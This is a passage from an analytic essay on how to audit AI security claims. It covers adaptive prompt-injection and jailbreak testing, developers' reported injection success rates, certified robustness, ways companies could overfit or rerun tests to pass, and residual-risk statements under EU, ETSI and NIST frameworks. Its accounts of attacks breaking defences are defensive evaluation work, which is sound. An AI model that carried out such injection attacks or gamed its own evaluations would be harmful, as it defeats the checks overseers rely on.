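- *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers bypassed all eight defences they tried against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50%.
- In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed up to 50.0% of the time against adaptive ones.
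- *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks and almost completely neutralised the fixed disguises, so adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining jailbreaks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an AI attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for such filters where the system must keep a known secret, because a program can search for it. Writing a program that recognises bad medical advice would be much harder.

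Fixed tests are still useful because they are inexpensive, anyone can repeat them, and a system that fails one has a weakness that attackers already know about. A pass is much weaker evidence about a system's security than a failure, so Nasr's team urges evaluators to try as hard as possible to break a defence.

A standard could require adaptive testing, but then the result would depend on the tester. MetaSecAlign failed at most 50% of the time in the June 2026 study and 96% of the time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but a company choosing between the two teams would have an obvious reason to pick the one that reported the lower failure rate.

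Even the same attack can vary in strength. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. One well-known attack scored 90.9% when they ran it from one software library and 26% from another, because of small differences in the code. An auditor who used the second library would have judged the classifier much safer than it was.

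A standard could guard against weak testers by first requiring them to break reference systems with known weaknesses. The standards body would keep several such systems, and a team would have to find most of the weaknesses before its failure to break a company's product counted as evidence. Laboratories similarly run a known positive sample alongside the samples they are testing.

### The figures in developers' system cards

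Developers now publish detailed prompt injection results, though many people read them in summaries. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, took the Fable 5 figures below from Anthropic's system card, and NeuralTrust, a security company, took the GPT-5.6 figures from OpenAI's. OpenAI's scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Setting | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
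| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 78.6% by the 200th attempt, 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | 80.41%, or 7.43% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Mythos Preview | Browser | 0.68%, or 0.00% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5 | Coding | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
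| GPT-5.6 Sol | Calling functions in other software | 0.910 | NeuralTrust |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Connectors to outside services | 1.000 | NeuralTrust |

Models have clearly improved on some of these tests, and the progress has continued. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

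The table would still be a poor basis for a pass mark. Opus 4.6 has a perfect result for coding and a very poor one for browsing, so it would meet a requirement of "attack success rate under 1%" only for coding. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass a requirement to average at least 0.95 across its two settings, although it scores well below that in the one where the model operates other software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) likewise reports low failure rates when attackers address the model directly and higher ones when attacks arrive through tools and outside content.

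In the coding results, Opus 4.8's rate is 2.09%, while the older Opus 4.6's was 0%. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the newer model is less resistant to attack or Anthropic made the test harder.

The meaning of a percentage also depends on what it measures. The Fable 5 test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance of success per attempt, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts, the system is far stronger.

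Comparing results from different developers is even harder because they use different tests, as VentureBeat found when it compared four of them. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with an outside benchmark, an attack tool called Shade, and its own browser test, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors. A buyer therefore can't use their percentages to determine which model better resists injection.

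### Mathematically certified robustness

A proof can avoid the problem of testing only a sample of attacks because it covers every attack in a defined set. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of verification as assessing whether a robustness condition holds within a defined region of inputs, or with a stated probability. For an image classifier, the condition might be that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the label it gives a particular picture.

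One way to get such a guarantee is randomised smoothing, which works as follows:

1. A program makes thousands of copies of the picture and adds random noise to each.
2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. A statistical test gives a lower bound, *p*, on the share of noisy copies that receive this label.
4. If *p* is above one half and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

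The method works because a small change to the picture shifts all the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. But the guarantee covers only small changes. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the certified size is 1.16, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of this size alters each value by less than one of its 255 steps of brightness. A large sticker on a road sign changes the picture by far more. The guarantee also applies to wrong labels, because the proof shows only that the label stays the same.

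Text is harder because nobody can change a word by 1%, but a filter can still come with a simple guarantee. Suppose a program checks a message in full, then with the last word removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and blocks the message if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags a harmful request when it appears alone, an attacker can't get that request through by adding up to 20 words at the end. This takes 21 checks. If the attacker may insert the 20 words anywhere in a 200-word message, the program would have to check more than 10²⁷ versions. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would miss even without the added words.

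For large language models, certificates like these cover only limited changes to an input, such as a few added words, and not everything a user might type. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept one as proof that a chatbot resists jailbreaks. Exact analysis of models this large also takes a great deal of computation.

Proving something about the software around the model is often easier. Some defences for AI agents, such as Progent and CaMeL, check the agent's actions against fixed rules, whatever the model has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them on AgentDojo's 629 security cases with an attacker who knows the rules. It also states beforehand how to interpret the result. If the attack success rate is "near-zero", these defences are stronger than the earlier ones, and if they fail as the earlier ones did, their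 published figures don't measure security. This is close to a proper decision rule, but a standard would have to replace "near-zero" with a number.

### Tuning to a known test

Once a standard names a test, companies have a reason to get better at that test. Nasr's team warns that developers who use known attacks to build a defence can easily overfit to them, so that the defence resists those attacks but not others. They add that defences reported to have near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

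Training a model against attacks is legitimate. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attacks its other models and learns from their responses, and used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol. On its hardest test of direct prompt injection, OpenAI reports one-sixth as many failures as its best model had four months earlier. That may well be a real gain in security, but if a developer uses the same attacker for training and for the official test, the score will probably overstate the model's resistance, so an auditor needs attacks that the developer hasn't trained on.

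A company can also pass by repeating the test. If the true success rate of attacks on a system is 1%, the system has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a successful attack. If the company runs the whole test 20 times, it has a 63% chance of at least one such result, and it could publish only that run. Small changes to the system between runs would make this look like ordinary development. A standard can prevent this by requiring the company to register each test before it starts and report every result.

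Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that one of its standard safety tests had become too easy for its models to give a useful signal, and introduced a harder one. It published results for both before retiring the old one, which is good practice because readers can relate the old results to the new. A threshold in a standard is harder to replace, because a committee has to agree on the revision and companies that have just passed the old test will have little reason to hurry.

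Keeping the attacks secret would reduce tuning to the test, but outsiders couldn't then check that it was fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the scoring rule, write new attacks for each audit, and release them afterward.

### One number or common rules of evidence?

These problems raise doubt about whether standards should contain thresholds at all. In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies to define common requirements for the evidence behind a robustness claim, rather than prescribe a single test, metric or threshold. These requirements would cover terminology, how to state a claim, minimum evidence, disclosure of the auditor's access, auditors' competence, reporting and reassessment. Methods and thresholds would vary with the system and its risks, and anyone who departed from the standard would have to justify doing so.

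The study began with 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and drew 43 requirements for audits from them. The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81% were in agreement, and the researchers added a requirement on outside suppliers in response to the comments.

This is useful evidence about what people in the field want from an audit, but weaker evidence for the advice on thresholds. The practitioners rated the 43 requirements but didn't choose between a fixed threshold and common rules, and 83% agreed that audits should use standardised metrics. Most respondents (57%) were aged 18 to 24, and about a third had taken part in auditing or assessing robustness. The researchers point out that agreement with a requirement doesn't show that it improves audits, and they haven't tested whether two auditors following their list would reach the same conclusion.

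Fixed numbers have two advantages that common rules can't fully replace. They make results comparable, which buyers of AI models badly need, as the differences between the four developers' tests show. One practitioner in the study defended standard metrics and procedures as important for consistent and comparable assessments. Fixed numbers also leave the audited company less room to choose, because a company that may set its own limit and only has to justify it can usually find a justification.

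A standard should probably fix the parts that a company would be tempted to weaken. These include the minimum number of separately designed attacks, the use of an upper bound instead of the observed rate, the testers' strength, and the duty to report every run. The limit can differ between a bank's assistant and a recipe app, as long as someone other than the company sets it. A standard could also set the limit with a formula, as it could for the bandwidth cap on model weights. For example, it might divide 5% by the number of attempts an attacker can make before the operator stops them.

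Suppose an operator blocks any account after 20 suspicious messages. The formula gives a limit of 0.25% per attempt, which takes 1,200 clean trials to support. The auditor would also have to check that the blocking works and that attackers can't open new accounts. An attacker with 50 accounts has 1,000 attempts, for which the same formula requires 60,000 clean trials.

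## What should a residual-risk statement say, and can it be checked?

Some attacks can still succeed against a system that meets a strict limit on attack success rate. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. In a residual-risk statement, the organisation describes that risk and a named person accepts it. Nobody can prove that an AI agent "resists prompt injection", but an organisation can prove which attacks it tested, which ones succeeded, what it left unfixed, who accepted the result, and when that acceptance expires. An auditor can check most of those facts, but will find it much harder to check whether the remaining risk is as small as the organisation believes.

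### How an organisation accepts a risk

The final draft of ISO's vocabulary, *Risk management* (2021), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Its predecessor, ISO Guide 73, defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, and notes that this can include unidentified risks. An organisation can't list or measure those, so even an honest residual-risk statement will be incomplete.

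Guide 73 defines risk acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk. Some definitions omit "informed", such as the one in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, "Decision to accept a risk". The word is useful because an auditor can check whether the manager who signed had received the test results.

An organisation needs a risk acceptance criterion to decide whether a residual risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a guide to managing security risks, covers these criteria in its chapter on preparation, two chapters before it covers the acceptance of residual risks. That is the right order, because an organisation that writes its criterion after seeing the results can always choose one that it meets.

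US federal agencies have a formal procedure for acceptance, which NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out. An authorising official decides whether an agency may operate a system, roughly as follows:

1. Assessors report on the system's controls, and the agency lists the weaknesses it plans to fix.
2. The official reviews both and decides which risks the agency has to reduce before it uses the system.
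3. After consulting the agency's senior official for risk management, the authorising official accepts the remaining risk or refuses permission. Nobody else in the agency can take over this decision.
4. The official issues a document with the decision, its conditions, an end date or review schedule, and any events that would trigger an early review.
5. The system's owner acknowledges the conditions, and the official keeps checking that the owner follows them.

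An agency may drop the end date if it monitors the system closely enough to keep the official informed, which could suit an AI system that changes every week.

An auditor can verify nearly all of this procedure, including whether the right person signed and whether the permission has expired. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much residual risk is acceptable, based on its own risk tolerance, so an official can follow the procedure and still accept a reckless amount of risk.

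### Residual vulnerabilities in Common Criteria evaluations

Product evaluations have a firmer rule for deciding which weaknesses may remain. Common Criteria (2022) is an international scheme for assessing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluation method compares each vulnerability with an attacker of a stated ability. Evaluators rate the "attack potential" needed to exploit the vulnerability as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High, based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment required.

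In the least demanding vulnerability analysis, a product fails if an attacker with less than Enhanced-Basic potential could exploit a vulnerability in the setting where customers will use the product. If exploiting the vulnerability takes Enhanced-Basic potential or more, the product can still pass, and the evaluator reports a residual vulnerability. The report must include a description of the vulnerability, where the evaluator learned of it, the security requirement it breaks, and the ratings for time, expertise and the other factors. A reader therefore knows what sort of attacker could still succeed.

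The list of residual vulnerabilities is much less complete than it may look. Evaluators don't have to search for vulnerabilities beyond the level they are testing. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, requires them to report only residual vulnerabilities in the next category up. If an evaluation covers Basic attackers and the evaluator notices a flaw that takes Moderate potential to exploit, they needn't report it, because Moderate is more than one category above Basic. CSEC's reason is that evaluators typically wouldn't recognise the hardest attacks anyway. A short list may therefore mean that the product is strong or that the search was limited.

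The ratings also go out of date. Common Criteria warns that published information and attack tools substantially increase what a given attacker can do. An expert might need three weeks to devise a prompt injection, but once somebody posts it online, a beginner can copy it in a minute. The residual vulnerability then becomes exploitable, although the product hasn't changed. CSEC recommends searching public databases again if more than 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report. Attacks on AI agents spread at least as fast, so a statement about an agent needs an expiry date.

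Finally, a vulnerability may count as residual only because of where the product is used. Evaluators can disregard a way of tampering with a device if only authorised people can reach the device. A customer who puts the same device in a public lobby doesn't have that protection, so a residual-risk statement should list the conditions of use that the evaluators assumed.

### What AI standards and laws ask for

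Standards and laws for AI require parts of such a statement but seldom the whole. Provision 5.1.3-2 of ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers to tell operators about security threats they have identified but can't resolve, and operators to pass this information on to end-users. An auditor can check whether these messages exist. But the standard only recommends describing in detail the risks, their potential impacts and how to respond, so one sentence about prompt injection could be enough.

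The provision also gives developers an incentive to look for fewer threats, because they then have fewer to report. It covers threats that developers *cannot* resolve, so a developer might argue that it doesn't apply to a flaw they could fix but consider too expensive. Another provision (5.2.5-3) only recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, so an operator may receive a warning without the evidence behind it.

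Provision 5.1.3-1.3 ties controls to the operator's "corporate risk tolerance" but doesn't require anyone to accept the remaining risk in writing. Provision 5.1.3-4 only recommends continuous monitoring "according to risk appetite". It also warns about the risk that remains despite controls, but that warning applies to every AI system, so a company that copies it into a residual-risk statement tells customers nothing about its own system.

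ETSI comes closest to a proper residual-risk statement in a provision about suppliers. Operators who use a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify that choice in writing, assess the risk, have mitigating controls, and share the justification with end-users (5.2.3-2 to 5.2.3-2.2). An auditor can ask for each of these documents.

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems and a wider range of harms, including harm to health and fundamental rights. (The Act's cybersecurity duty is in Article 15.) Providers must manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". They should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then mitigate what they can't eliminate, and give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. Judging the overall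 risk is sensible because ten independent hazards that each have a 1% chance of causing harm together have nearly a 10% chance. An auditor can check that the provider judged the overall risk and every hazard on its list. But Article 9(5) gives no criterion for "acceptable", and under internal control the provider makes the judgement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more exact about criteria. It calls for developers of the most capable models to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The developer still chooses the tiers and the margin, but this gives an auditor something close to a decision rule,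 provided the developer wrote the tiers down before testing the model.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, has gone furthest in writing about particular threats. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) match threats to AI systems with 100 security controls from NIST's catalogue and describe the residual risk for each threat. For prompt injection, they write that instructions can arrive from any data source the operator doesn't control, and that unknown flaws in a model's logic may let harmless-looking prompts through. This is a good starting point, but it describes the technology in general rather than a particular system. For attacks on the power supply, they write that with proper planning "there should be little residual risk". An auditor could check the plan but couldn't verify that the remaining risk is "little".

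Kressel and colleagues define residual risk as the part that organisations must "accept, transfer, ignore, or manage through other means", such as insurance. Without a signed record, an outsider can't tell whether a company has accepted a risk or ignored it. Their framework leaves NIST's authorisation step largely unchanged, so a federal official would accept AI risks in the same way as any others.

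### Two statements about the same agent

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent called RepairDesk, which reads tenants' emails and books repairs. The association, the agent and all the figures are invented. A weak statement might read:

> We built RepairDesk with strong safeguards and tested it rigorously against prompt injection. As with any AI system, some residual risk remains. Management considers this risk low and acceptable, and will review it regularly.

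Here is a stronger one, with a way to check each part:

| Part | Statement | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| System | RepairDesk 3.1, with the settings in file RD-31. It reads emails, searches repair records and books jobs of up to £300 each. | Compare the running system with the file |
| Tests | From 5 to 16 October 2026, four outside testers who knew how our filters work sent 600 separately written attacks by email. | Read the testers' contract and records |
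| Failures | Nine attacks succeeded. Seven booked a false job and two revealed another tenant's phone number. We then restricted the agent's access to records. When the testers repeated all 600 attacks, three booked false jobs and none revealed data. | Count the successes in the testers' records and repeat some of the attacks |
| Remaining risk | An email can still trigger a false booking. The booking system lets the agent book five jobs a day, and staff must approve any others, so false bookings can cost us at most £1,500 a day. | Try to make the agent book a sixth job |
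| Not tested | Instructions hidden in photos, and attacks by our own staff. | Compare the test plan with the threat model |
| Estimate | We expect fewer than five false bookings a year. This is our security lead's judgement. | Wait, and count the false bookings that come to light |
| Criterion | We decided on 1 September to accept no known way of obtaining another tenant's data, and a maximum loss of £2,000 a day from false bookings. | Check the date and the arithmetic |
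| Acceptance | Priya Nair, operations director, accepted the remaining risk on 30 October after reading the test report. | Check the signature, the director's authority and the documents the director received |
| Expiry | 30 April 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its instructions or its permissions, if data leaks, or if staff find more than two false bookings in a month. | Compare the change and incident logs with these conditions |
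| Notice | On 2 November we told tenants about false bookings and how to cancel one. | Read the notice |

The weak statement may be true, but no evidence could show that it is false. It gives no number for "low" and no interval for "regularly", and the association could reuse the text for a different product by changing the name. In the strong statement, nearly every row makes a claim that an auditor could show to be false.

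The strong statement also makes the association look worse. A tenant who compares it with a neighbouring landlord's weak statement will see that the association reports nine successful attacks while the landlord claims "strong safeguards". Companies are therefore unlikely to write strong statements voluntarily, so a standard would have to require the same entries from everyone.

The most useful row is probably the one on remaining risk. The association can't prove how often an attack will succeed, but it can limit the damage a successful attack can do. The booking system enforces this limit regardless of what the agent has read, so the auditor can test it without knowing every possible attack. The cap on data leaving a data centre works much the same way.

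The figure is still open to question. A loss of £1,500 a day could reach £273,000 by the expiry date if nobody noticed. The rule about two false bookings in a month should stop the losses long before then, but only if staff recognise the bookings as false. The figure also leaves out harm to tenants, such as a day without heating because false jobs took up the heating engineer's time.

The second set of test results is weaker evidence than the first because the association had already seen the 600 attacks when it changed the system. Reporting both sets lets the reader see this, whereas a statement with only the second set would suggest a failure rate of 0.5% and no leaks.

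### What can an auditor confirm?

An auditor can confirm that the strong statement exists, that the director signed it before the association relied on it, and that it hasn't expired. Checking that it is complete takes more work. The auditor should list every successful attack in the testers' records and look for each one in the statement, then trace each figure in the statement back to the records.

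This comparison is reliable only if the records are complete. If the association hired two teams and didn't disclose the one that broke more, the statement could still match the records the auditor sees. To catch this, the auditor could look for invoices from other security firms and get the records directly from the testers. It also helps if the testers document their attacks thoroughly. Common Criteria requires enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the tests and get an equivalent result.

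The auditor usually can't confirm that the remaining risk is as small as stated. *Why is residual risk so important?*, an explainer from the consultancy Advisera, notes that organisations usually assess residual risk with the same method and scales as the original risk, but account for the effect of their controls. A company might rate the likelihood of prompt injection at 4 out of 5 without filters and 2 with them. An auditor can see both ratings in the file, but the drop from 4 to 2 depends on how well the filters stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. "Resists prompt injection" was impossible to verify for the same reason.

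The association's estimate of fewer than five false bookings a year has the same weakness. It depends on how many people will attack the agent and how skilled they are, and the test measured neither. Twenty false bookings by January would show that the estimate was wrong. Finding none would be encouraging but wouldn't prove the estimate right, because some false bookings may look like ordinary repairs. Asking for numbers is still worthwhile even when nobody can verify them at the time, because a regulator who collected hundreds of such estimates could at least find out which companies are regularly too optimistic.

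An auditor's report should say that the residual-risk statement agrees with the test records and that the director accepted the risk. If the report says that the residual risk is low, the auditor has adopted the company's opinion.

### Boilerplate, other people's risk and help for attackers

Companies may copy residual-risk statements from each other until nobody reads them. *SAFE-AI* shows how easily this can happen. Kressel and colleagues use identical text for the residual risk of direct and indirect prompt injection, although an operator would defend against the two differently. One sentence about insider threats appears under five threats. The entry on evading an AI model, in a framework meant for any organisation, mentions forms that get past "an IRS gatekeeper", which looks like a leftover from work for the American tax agency. Some repetition is reasonable, because the same weakness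 can affect many systems and a general framework has no test results to report. But if a company pasted these paragraphs into its own statement, the result would look impressive but contain no information about its product.

A standard can make copying harder by requiring facts that belong to one system, such as its version, its failed tests and the name of the person who accepted the risk. An auditor can also refuse to count any text that would be equally true of a competitor's product. A company could use an AI model to invent convincing details, but an auditor who compares them with the testers' records should catch that. Copying will still be easiest in the parts that no records support, especially the estimate of the remaining risk.

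A more serious objection is that the people who accept a risk are often not the people who would suffer from it. ISO defines a risk owner as someone with "the accountability and authority to manage risk", which fits the operations director but not the tenants. ETSI's reference to *corporate* risk tolerance has the same problem, because a company can tolerate a great deal of risk if its customers bear the losses.

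NIST deals with part of this by requiring the authorising official to consider risks to individuals, other organisations and the country, as well as to the agency. It also allows an agency that uses another organisation's cloud service to have its own official accept the risk in a signed decision. A large business could insist on something similar before buying an AI agent. RepairDesk's tenants can't, because they won't move house to avoid a booking system. The notice tells them about the risk, but receiving it doesn't mean they have agreed to that risk.

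Better wording won't solve this, but a statement can at least identify who would bear each loss, so that a regulator or a court can see when a company has accepted a risk on other people's behalf. Someone outside the company should set the acceptance criterion when the harm could be serious. The association could reasonably decide for itself how much money to risk on false bookings, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how many tenants' phone numbers it may leak.

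Disclosure can also help attackers. An attacker who reads that nobody tested photos knows what to try next. Telling all the users of a public chatbot about an unresolved threat, as ETSI requires, means telling some attackers too. NIST has agencies protect the sensitive parts of their authorisation documents, including details of vulnerabilities.

The usual solution would be to write two versions. The public version would give the kinds of attack that succeeded, how often they did, the possible harm and the expiry date. The full version would add the working attacks and go only to the auditor and the operator, and the auditor would confirm that the two versions agreed. The public version would still help attackers a little, but most people who attack an agent that accepts photos will probably think of putting instructions in one. Tenants gain more from the disclosure than attackers do, because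 a tenant who knows about false bookings can cancel one. The association can withhold a detail that would help attackers but not users until it has fixed the flaw, as long as it states in the public version that it has withheld something.

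## How do laws and company pledges word their security duties?

Laws on AI security tend to be vaguer than the standards that support them. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle, as quoted in INNOQ's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. Paragraph 5, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

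"Resilient" has the same problem as ETSI's "withstand", because the Act doesn't specify how strong the attacker is or how many successful attacks are too many. The Act does describe the attacker as an "unauthorised third party", but lawyers could dispute whether that includes a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot, since the customer has permission to use it but not to change how it behaves.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. An auditor can measure this resilience by comparing the system's performance before and during an attack, but still needs to know how large a drop counts as a failure.

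Article 13 contains a related duty that is easier to check. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system. An auditor can check whether the statement is there and compare it with the test records. But the provider chooses the level, much as a company chooses its own schedule for replacing credentials under OWASP's standard.

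### Why legislators write "appropriate"

The Act covers systems that mark exams, assess asylum claims and help run power grids, so no single number would suit them all. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

Numbers also go out of date, and laws are slow to change. The European Parliament and the Council had to pass a new regulation to postpone some of the Act's dates. A broad word, like ETSI's "withstand", doesn't need updating. Negotiators can probably also agree on "appropriate" more easily than on a figure.

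When a law states only the required result, it is harder for companies to know in advance whether they comply, and for anyone else to check. The EU addresses this by putting the result in the law and leaving the method of demonstrating it to harmonised standards.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Bisconti and Galisai describe how a harmonised standard comes to have legal effect:

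1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and names the legal provisions it should support.
2. A joint technical committee drafts the text.
3. An annex matches the standard's requirements to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the match.
4. National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote on the final text.
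5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step gives the standard its legal effect. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider must still obey the law, but the burden of evidence shifts to the authorities.

If an attacker manipulates a system that ranks job applicants, a provider that used a cited standard can show that it followed the relevant clauses. A regulator who still thinks the system broke the law then has to explain why. If there is no cited standard, the provider has to explain why the safeguards it chose were appropriate.

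If a clause in the standard tells the provider to take "appropriate" measures, the provider can gain the presumption of conformity by meeting a requirement as vague as the one in the Act. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague match between the standard and the law weakens that presumption and makes litigation more likely.

However, they don't think general standards should contain all the numbers. They want these standards to define families of tests and the evidence to keep, while separate profiles for sectors such as health care or rail set the pass marks. This would be a good way to combine comparable tests with suitable limits. But until a sector has a profile, its providers will have a testing method without an externally set limit.

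### The draft European cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard known as prEN 18282, is intended to spell out what Article 15(5) requires. According to iTeh Standards, the draft went to national bodies for comment on 7 May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the public comment period in Germany. iTeh Standards lists the draft as not harmonised, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

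The companion standard on quality management is further along. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that it reached the close of its formal vote on 11 June 2026. So the EU came closer to agreeing on how a provider should organise its work than on how it should protect its system from attack.

Late standards are one reason the EU postponed the duties themselves. In its text of the amending law, the Council of the EU refers to the "delayed preparation of standards". European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the resulting law, dates from 8 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

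- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

If the Commission hasn't cited a cybersecurity standard by then, Article 15 will still apply, and providers will have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard adequately achieves its goal. A provider works through the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then through safeguards, testing and documentation. For example, the draft has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning attacks.

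Several parts of the standard could fix problems in ETSI's. A binding annex lists AI-specific assets, which would help an auditor decide what belongs in an inventory. The testing chapter covers what the attacker knows and the acceptance criteria, which are both missing from the "withstand" provision. But the section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and the standard has to serve every kind of high-risk system, so it probably leaves providers to set most pass marks. The coverage of threats related to generative AI is also short, at about a page.

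The introduction also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with an alternative, if the provider justifies it in the technical documentation. Some flexibility makes sense, because a standard can require something that nobody can yet build, as the SL5 standard does with one detector. An auditor can confirm that the provider wrote a justification, but two auditors could easily disagree about what was attainable for a company with 40 employees. They would have less to disagree about if the committee listed the techniques that providers may replace and the reasons it would accept.

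CEN-CENELEC states that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A presumption of conformity therefore means only that a provider is presumed to have met its legal duty. A customer would be mistaken to infer from it that nobody can break the system.

### From Article 15 to a check on a vehicle

Researchers have tried to supply checks without waiting for the standards. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, break the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 narrower requirements and 66 checks. They apply the result to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside its vehicles. The duty to resist attacks passes through these stages:

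| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Law | Article 15: be resilient against attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |
| Requirement | Technical robustness and safety |
| Narrower requirement | Robustness to attacks |
| Check | "Examine whether adversarial testing is conducted to uncover vulnerabilities" |
| Scania's system | Tested with artificial attacks, including manipulated timing messages |

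An auditor could do that check in an hour by asking for the test reports. But the law requires a resilient system, and Scania would pass the check as long as somebody had attacked the system, even if the detector had missed every manipulated message. ETSI's provision on testing before release has the same gap.

Other checks in the scheme keep more of the original duty. One is whether data is encrypted in storage and in transit, which an auditor can test directly. Another is whether a model's confidence scores are "appropriately aligned" with its performance, which reintroduces the vague word.

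A much better check for Scania's detector might require it to catch at least 950 of 1,000 manipulated messages written by testers outside the development team, with no more than one false alarm in 100 hours of normal driving. (These figures are invented.) The case study says the documentation should include a detection rate, but it doesn't give the rate or a minimum. People who know what happens to a lorry when the detector misses an attack are best placed to set a minimum.

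The Scania table also mixes records with plans. The entry on adversarial testing describes something the engineers had done, so an auditor can use it as a lead to evidence. The entry on backup arrangements only requires the engineers to ensure that the detector can fall back on simpler rules.

Buscemi and colleagues call their scheme of checks non-prescriptive and expect regulators and industries to add their own measures. Companies can use it to look up which documents and tests relate to which article. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* offers similar yes-or-no checks, such as whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests. Turning a law into a checklist makes compliance easier to verify, but often by replacing a duty about the system with a duty about its paperwork.

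### The EU code of practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

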